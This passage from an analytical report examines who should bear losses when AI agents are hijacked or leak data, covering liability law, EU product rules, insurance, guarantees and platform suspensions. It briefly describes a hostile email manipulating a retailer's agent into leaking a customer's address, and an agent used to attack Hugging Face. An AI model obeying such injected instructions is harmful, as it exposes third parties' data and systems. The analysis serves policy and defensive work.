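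Responsibility for the theft at Context.ai is harder to assign. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) quotes Context.ai as saying that a Vercel employee had granted its product "Allow All" permissions and that Vercel's own settings seemed to have allowed this. Either company could therefore have prevented the breach at Vercel. The cheapest avoider may also differ from one loss to another, since Vercel was well placed to protect its customers' secrets but could not protect the other organisations whose tokens Context.ai held.

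If a hostile email manipulates the retailer's agent into leaking a past customer's address, the retailer is usually best placed to have prevented it, because it can limit which records the agent looks up and whom it writes to. The model provider cannot reliably prevent the manipulation, and the customer has no control over the agent. If the retailer bought a finished agent whose permissions it cannot narrow, the software firm that sold it can prevent the leak at lower cost than the retailer can.

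The owner of an open endpoint could add a login or restrict outgoing connections, but someone else may be able to prevent the harm more cheaply. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was running the attacking agent and could presumably have contained it for less than it would have cost thousands of strangers to secure every machine it might use. If the attacker is a criminal whom nobody can find, the endpoint's owner may be the remaining party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

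### Why outsiders rarely collect

Many of the people harmed have no contract with the deployer. Context.ai says Vercel was not its customer, although one Vercel employee had signed up for its product. Vercel's customers had an even less direct connection to Context.ai. Without a contract, they would usually have to show that Context.ai owed them a duty of care and broke it.

Courts in many countries also hesitate to compensate pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or property damage. They worry that a single mistake could produce endless claims. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from businesses that lost trade because of a nearby gas leak but suffered no physical harm. A firm that spends weeks investigating an intrusion launched from someone else's machine may meet the same objection.

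Liability is also harder to establish when the chain of causes is long. The victim has to find the deployer first, and even the companies involved may not know what happened. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through AI tool* reports that Context.ai missed the stolen tokens at first, even though it had hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate. Courts also usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. If the attacker could easily have found another open endpoint, the owner of the one they used has a reasonable defence.

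When harm spreads from one party to others, courts have sometimes held the careless party liable only to the first one harmed. Kunreuther and Heal cite an old New York ruling under which someone who carelessly starts a fire is liable to the owner of the first building, but not to the owners of buildings it spreads to. As of 2002, they knew of no case in which a court had held one party liable to another for failing to invest in protection.

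When many deployers contribute to the same harm, each one's share may be too small to sue over. If a criminal uses 10,000 hijacked agents, each from a different deployer, to knock a company offline and causes £1 million in losses, an equal split leaves each deployer responsible for £100. No sensible victim would sue for that, so the deployers would all escape liability, although together they made the attack possible.

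Small firms may also be unable to pay the full damages. In the invented risk register, an attack launched from the retailer's machine has a 4% chance in a year and would cost others £300,000. If the retailer had only £100,000 to lose, its expected liability would be £4,000 a year instead of £12,000. Blocking unneeded connections would still be worthwhile because it would cut that liability by £3,200. Limited funds therefore weaken the incentive to buy expensive protection much more than the incentive to change a few settings.

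### What the courts have done so far

Some American judges have allowed people to sue technology suppliers they never dealt with. According to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024), a federal judge in California found in 2024 that Accellion, which sold a file-transfer product to other organisations, had plausibly owed a duty of care to consumers whose data was exposed through it. In October 2025 a judge let negligence claims by Los Angeles parents and students proceed against Snowflake, a data company whose customers had accounts without multi-factor login. Their relationship was with the school district, which used Snowflake, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025).

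A contractor can face similar claims. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) describes a suit accusing the contractor Movate of contributing to a 2024 breach at PowerSchool, an education platform. The breach exposed data about nearly 50 million students and teachers. In March 2026 the judge found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged negligence.

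These rulings decided only that the claims could go ahead, and winning the next stage may bring the plaintiffs very little money. The judge in the Accellion case let the plaintiffs sue as a group, but only for nominal damages, a token sum that doesn't depend on the size of the loss. Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* reports that the judge later refused to broaden that order, even though the plaintiffs had brought in a new damages expert. A company can therefore owe strangers a duty of care and still pay far less than the harm it caused them.

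The Drift theft led to a lawsuit within two months. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) describes a proposed class action in Georgia against Salesloft and AppFolio on behalf of more than 72,000 people who had done business with property companies that used AppFolio's software. The plaintiffs are therefore asking a court to trace the harm through several companies.

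Others sued Salesforce, where the stolen customer records were kept. By September 2025 there were 14 such suits, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025). The plaintiffs argued that Salesforce should have secured its platform better, and Salesforce replied that nobody had breached it. Many of these suits concern a separate wave of thefts, in which criminals tricked the staff of Salesforce's customers, but whether a platform is liable when nobody has breached it also matters for Drift. If Salesforce's defence succeeds, the company will have little legal reason to restrict what connected products can do.

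The litigation has been slow and scattered. In its *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer* (2025), the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation refused to combine 41 actions over thefts from different Salesforce customers because each theft involved a different employee, different precautions and different data, and most of the complaints did not mention Salesforce. The panel combined the cases against TransUnion because 54 suits in five districts arose from one breach. Victims of one big breach can thus share the cost of suing more easily than victims of many similar small ones.

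In January 2026 a judge merged 13 class actions against Salesforce itself, according to Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's docket for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation* shows that Salesforce asked the court in May to dismiss the combined complaint. The hearing on that request was set for 29 October, more than a year after the thefts, and concerned only whether the case could continue. Two Air France customers had already dropped their suit against the airline in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Air France Customers Drop Lawsuit Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025).

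All of these suits are about personal data, so they are much weaker evidence about whether a company attacked from the retailer's machine could recover its costs.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends product liability to software, including software that customers use through the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Some victims will therefore have to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive will apply to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

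Several of its provisions fit agents well. A manufacturer that can still send out updates legally keeps control of its product, so it may be liable for defects that appear after the sale. A hacker's role in exploiting a security defect does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for the damage. A company that builds free, non-commercial software into a product it sells can be liable for defects in that software, even though the volunteers who wrote it are not.

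But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), written for German readers, identifies lost data as a new ground for consumers' claims. If a hijacked agent deleted someone's family photographs, the owner might be able to recover the cost of restoring them. A freelance developer who lost working files could not, because the directive excludes data that people use for work, even if they also use it privately.

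The directive does not cover most of the losses in the agent incidents. A leaked address is a privacy infringement, which the directive leaves to other laws, and a supplier's loss to fraud is purely economic, which the directive excludes. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company. People whose data leaks can still seek compensation under the EU's data-protection regulation, which covers distress as well as financial loss, but they generally have to show that someone broke the regulation.

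The directive also puts pressure mainly on the firm that sells an agent, while the retailer that chose the agent's permissions is usually just a customer. The directive may still help, because a software firm that expects claims has a reason to ship a safer product, beyond its duties under the Cyber Resilience Act.

### What an insurance premium could do

Insurance can make a firm careless because someone else pays for its mistakes, but it can also make the firm more careful if the insurer charges less for good security. A refund cap that reduces the retailer's expected losses by £8,000 a year also reduces the insurer's expected claims by up to that amount, so the insurer can offer a discount that easily covers the £500 cost. An insurer that has seen hundreds of claims may also know better than the retailer which measures work.

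A typical cyber policy has two parts. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as investigation costs and interrupted business. Third-party cover pays for legal claims that others make against the policyholder. Insurers don't pay people who are harmed but have no legal claim, so they have no reason to include that harm in premiums.

Insurance therefore has largely the same gaps as liability. If nobody can successfully sue the retailer over attacks from its machine, blocking unneeded connections saves the insurer only £32 a year, so the insurer will offer a discount of no more than that. If the retailer had to pay for all the harm, the same block would save the insurer £9,632.

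Kunreuther and Heal identified another problem, which arises when firms are connected. An insurer normally pays for its own client's losses, whoever caused them, partly because it is hard to prove where a failure began. In their example of two firms, protection costs 95. If neither firm has it and one invests, that firm's expected losses fall by 80 and the other's by 180. An insurer that covers only the investing firm can offer a discount of at most 80, which is less than the cost of protection, while an insurer that covers both could offer up to 260.

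A single insurer for everyone, or a public insurance scheme, would therefore have a stronger incentive to reward protection than competing insurers do. A tax of slightly more than 15 on each unprotected firm would also close the gap in this example. But a monopoly insurer could charge too much, and it would ignore harm to anyone it did not insure, such as the retailer's past customers.

Besides offering discounts, an insurer can refuse to cover a firm that lacks basic protection. But insurers set such conditions to reduce claims, so they will address only the settings that cause claims. An insurer might require short-lived tokens and a person's approval for large payments, yet set no limits on where the agent's machine can connect.

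### Losses that arrive together

Insurers rely on most of their clients not claiming at once. Suppose an insurer covers the 1,000 deployers from the earlier example, each with a 1% yearly chance of a £50,000 claim, so the expected claim is £500 per client per year. If the breaches are independent, the insurer can hold enough money for about 20 claims and almost never run out, but if all the clients share one flaw, it needs enough for 1,000 claims.

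| | Independent flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per client | £500 | £500 |
| Money the insurer must hold | £1 million | £50 million |
| Yearly cost of holding it, at 5% | £50,000 | £2.5 million |
| Premium per client, before other costs | £550 | £3,000 |

The shared flaw makes insurance more than five times as expensive, even though each client is no more likely to suffer a breach. This could be useful because an insurer, unlike a single deployer, could see the shared risk in its own accounts and charge clients less if they use a different connector.

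Insurers can exclude or cap losses they find too dangerous. After the NotPetya cyberattack, Merck's insurers refused to pay a claim of about $1.4 billion, citing an exclusion for acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the parties settled the remaining dispute. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its cyber insurers to exclude catastrophic attacks backed by governments. An exclusion protects the insurer from bankruptcy but leaves the loss with the policyholder or the policyholder's victims.

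Some insurers have begun to do the same with AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to claims connected with almost any use of AI. Neither exclusion necessarily affects a separate cyber policy, which would normally be the one to cover a stolen token. A retailer with several policies could still find that each insurer expects another to pay.

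An insurance exclusion might make a deployer more careful, since it would have to pay successful claims itself. But a small deployer might go out of business and leave its victims with nothing.

Other insurers now sell cover for risks that these clauses exclude. In 2025 Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, for losses when an AI product performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its cover for agents to a security and safety standard, AIUC-1, which includes tests in which outsiders attack the agent. Conditions like these come close to charging lower premiums for more secure agents. They are most likely to help where buyers demand an insured agent, because those buyers are protecting themselves.

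### Money set aside in advance

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes that deployers bear the cost of the expected harm from their agents and post financial guarantees, meaning money that a firm sets aside, or that a backer promises to pay, before anything goes wrong. It also proposes that the law make firms account for rare but very large losses, so that reckless firms can't undercut careful ones. It expects some companies to make a business of guaranteeing agents' work, which it calls "Liability-as-a-Service".

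A guarantee would pay victims when the firm responsible cannot. If the retailer had to arrange £300,000 of cover before connecting its agent to the internet, its victims could recover their whole loss even if the retailer had only £100,000. The backer would probably want to inspect the network settings first, because its own money would be at risk, and could refuse a retailer that had left everything open.

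It would be difficult to decide how large a guarantee to require, because nobody has a long record of harm from agents. A guarantee based on a guess could be far too small, or so large that it keeps harmless agents off the market. It would also favour large companies, which can raise the money more cheaply, and it would not help victims who cannot identify the deployer or prove their claim.

The paper accepts that systemic losses may be uninsurable. A backer of thousands of deployers has the same problem as an insurer if those deployers all fail together. The paper also warns that people who use AI to check AI may gain false confidence, because the systems can share blind spots. If several backers relied on the same automated test, they might all approve the same unsafe agents.

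### Cut off within hours

A platform can act without proving anything in court. It can refuse connectors that request a whole database when they need one record. It can also require a code inspection before approving a connector and again whenever the code changes, since a certificate for last month's version is little evidence that today's is safe. If attackers compromise a connector, the platform can revoke every token it holds. Salesforce and Salesloft cut off Drift this way, while the lawsuits over Salesforce data were still at an early stage a year later.

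A fast response still depends on detection, and the Drift thieves had already been copying records for nearly two weeks. A large model provider may notice some attacks sooner because it can see the same hostile text reaching many deployers. It can then block that text or suspend the affected agents. The internet providers' quarantines suggest that suspension may work even on owners who would lose little from an attack themselves.

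A platform sometimes has to suspend a connector before it is sure that a theft is happening. Suppose 700 companies use the connector and each would lose £2,000 from a day without it, or £1.4 million in total. If a real theft would cost the companies and outsiders £14 million a day, the platform should suspend the connector once it thinks a theft is at least 10% likely, rather than wait for proof.

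A platform earns money from connected products and could lose customers if it interrupts their work, while outsiders bear much of the loss from theft. It may therefore wait too long to act. It may also be reluctant to investigate a popular connector or to admit that the weakness is in its own service.

A platform can have the opposite temptation when a competitor owns the connector. In 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of its messaging service, Slack, to stop outside companies from copying and storing messages in bulk. Salesforce said the change protected customers' data, but it also hindered companies whose AI search tools compete with Salesforce's. Salesforce may have wanted both effects, and a customer or small software firm has few ways to find out which mattered more.

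A mistaken suspension could put a small connector maker out of business. Its customers might leave before the platform answered its emails, and its contract may give it no right to an explanation. A reasonable compromise would let the platform suspend first but require it to give reasons promptly and allow an independent review within days. Permanently removing a product would then take longer, but the platform could still respond to emergencies just as quickly.

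Platforms also have limited reach, because a deployer can run an open model on its own computer and connect it to the internet without anyone's approval. A deployer that does depend on a platform may move to a more permissive one if the rules are inconvenient. The rules that platforms write for their own customers also tend to protect those customers before anyone else.

### Which losses each approach would reach

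Liability and insurance put a price on harm, while platform rules mostly try to prevent it rather than make the deployer pay for it. The table compares how well each would deal with losses to outsiders.

| Loss to outsiders | Liability | Insurance | Platform rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked personal data | Claims exist, but awards may be very small | Follows those claims, unless the policy excludes AI | Narrow permissions limit how much leaks |
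| Customers' costs after a token theft | Often depends on their contracts | Their own insurers may pay instead of the careless supplier | Revocation stops further access |
| Damage from a tampered update | EU law covers individuals' property and private data | Follows successful claims | A software registry can withdraw the update |
| Attack from an open endpoint | Weak, especially if the attacker had alternatives | Almost nothing to price | The host can restrict outgoing connections |
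| Many failures at once | Defendants may run out of money | Insurers may cap or exclude the loss | Can stop the spread, unless the platform is the shared flaw |

Liability and insurance help least when an attack comes from an open endpoint. The machine's host can see suspicious traffic leaving its network and restrict it, but has little reason of its own to do so.

Liability could give hosting companies a reason to limit the harm agents cause, if courts held the host liable instead of the customer. Victims could find the host much more easily than a small, anonymous deployer, and the host could usually afford to pay. The host could recover some of the money by charging more for unrestricted connections, so customers would pay for some of the risk they create. But a host worried about liability might forbid legitimate work, such as security testing. Holding it liable only if it ignored a warning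 or left out a standard safeguard would reduce that danger, but would lead to more argument in court about what the standard should be.

Leaks of personal data need a different remedy. The people harmed can often identify the company, and some courts accept that it owed them a duty, so the main problem is that awards are too small. With a fixed minimum payment for each person, they would not have to prove how much a leaked address harmed them. Even £20 each would turn a leak of 50,000 addresses into a £1 million liability, which an insurer would factor into the premium. A liability that large could also bankrupt a small retailer over a leak that did little harm, so the minimum would have to be modest.
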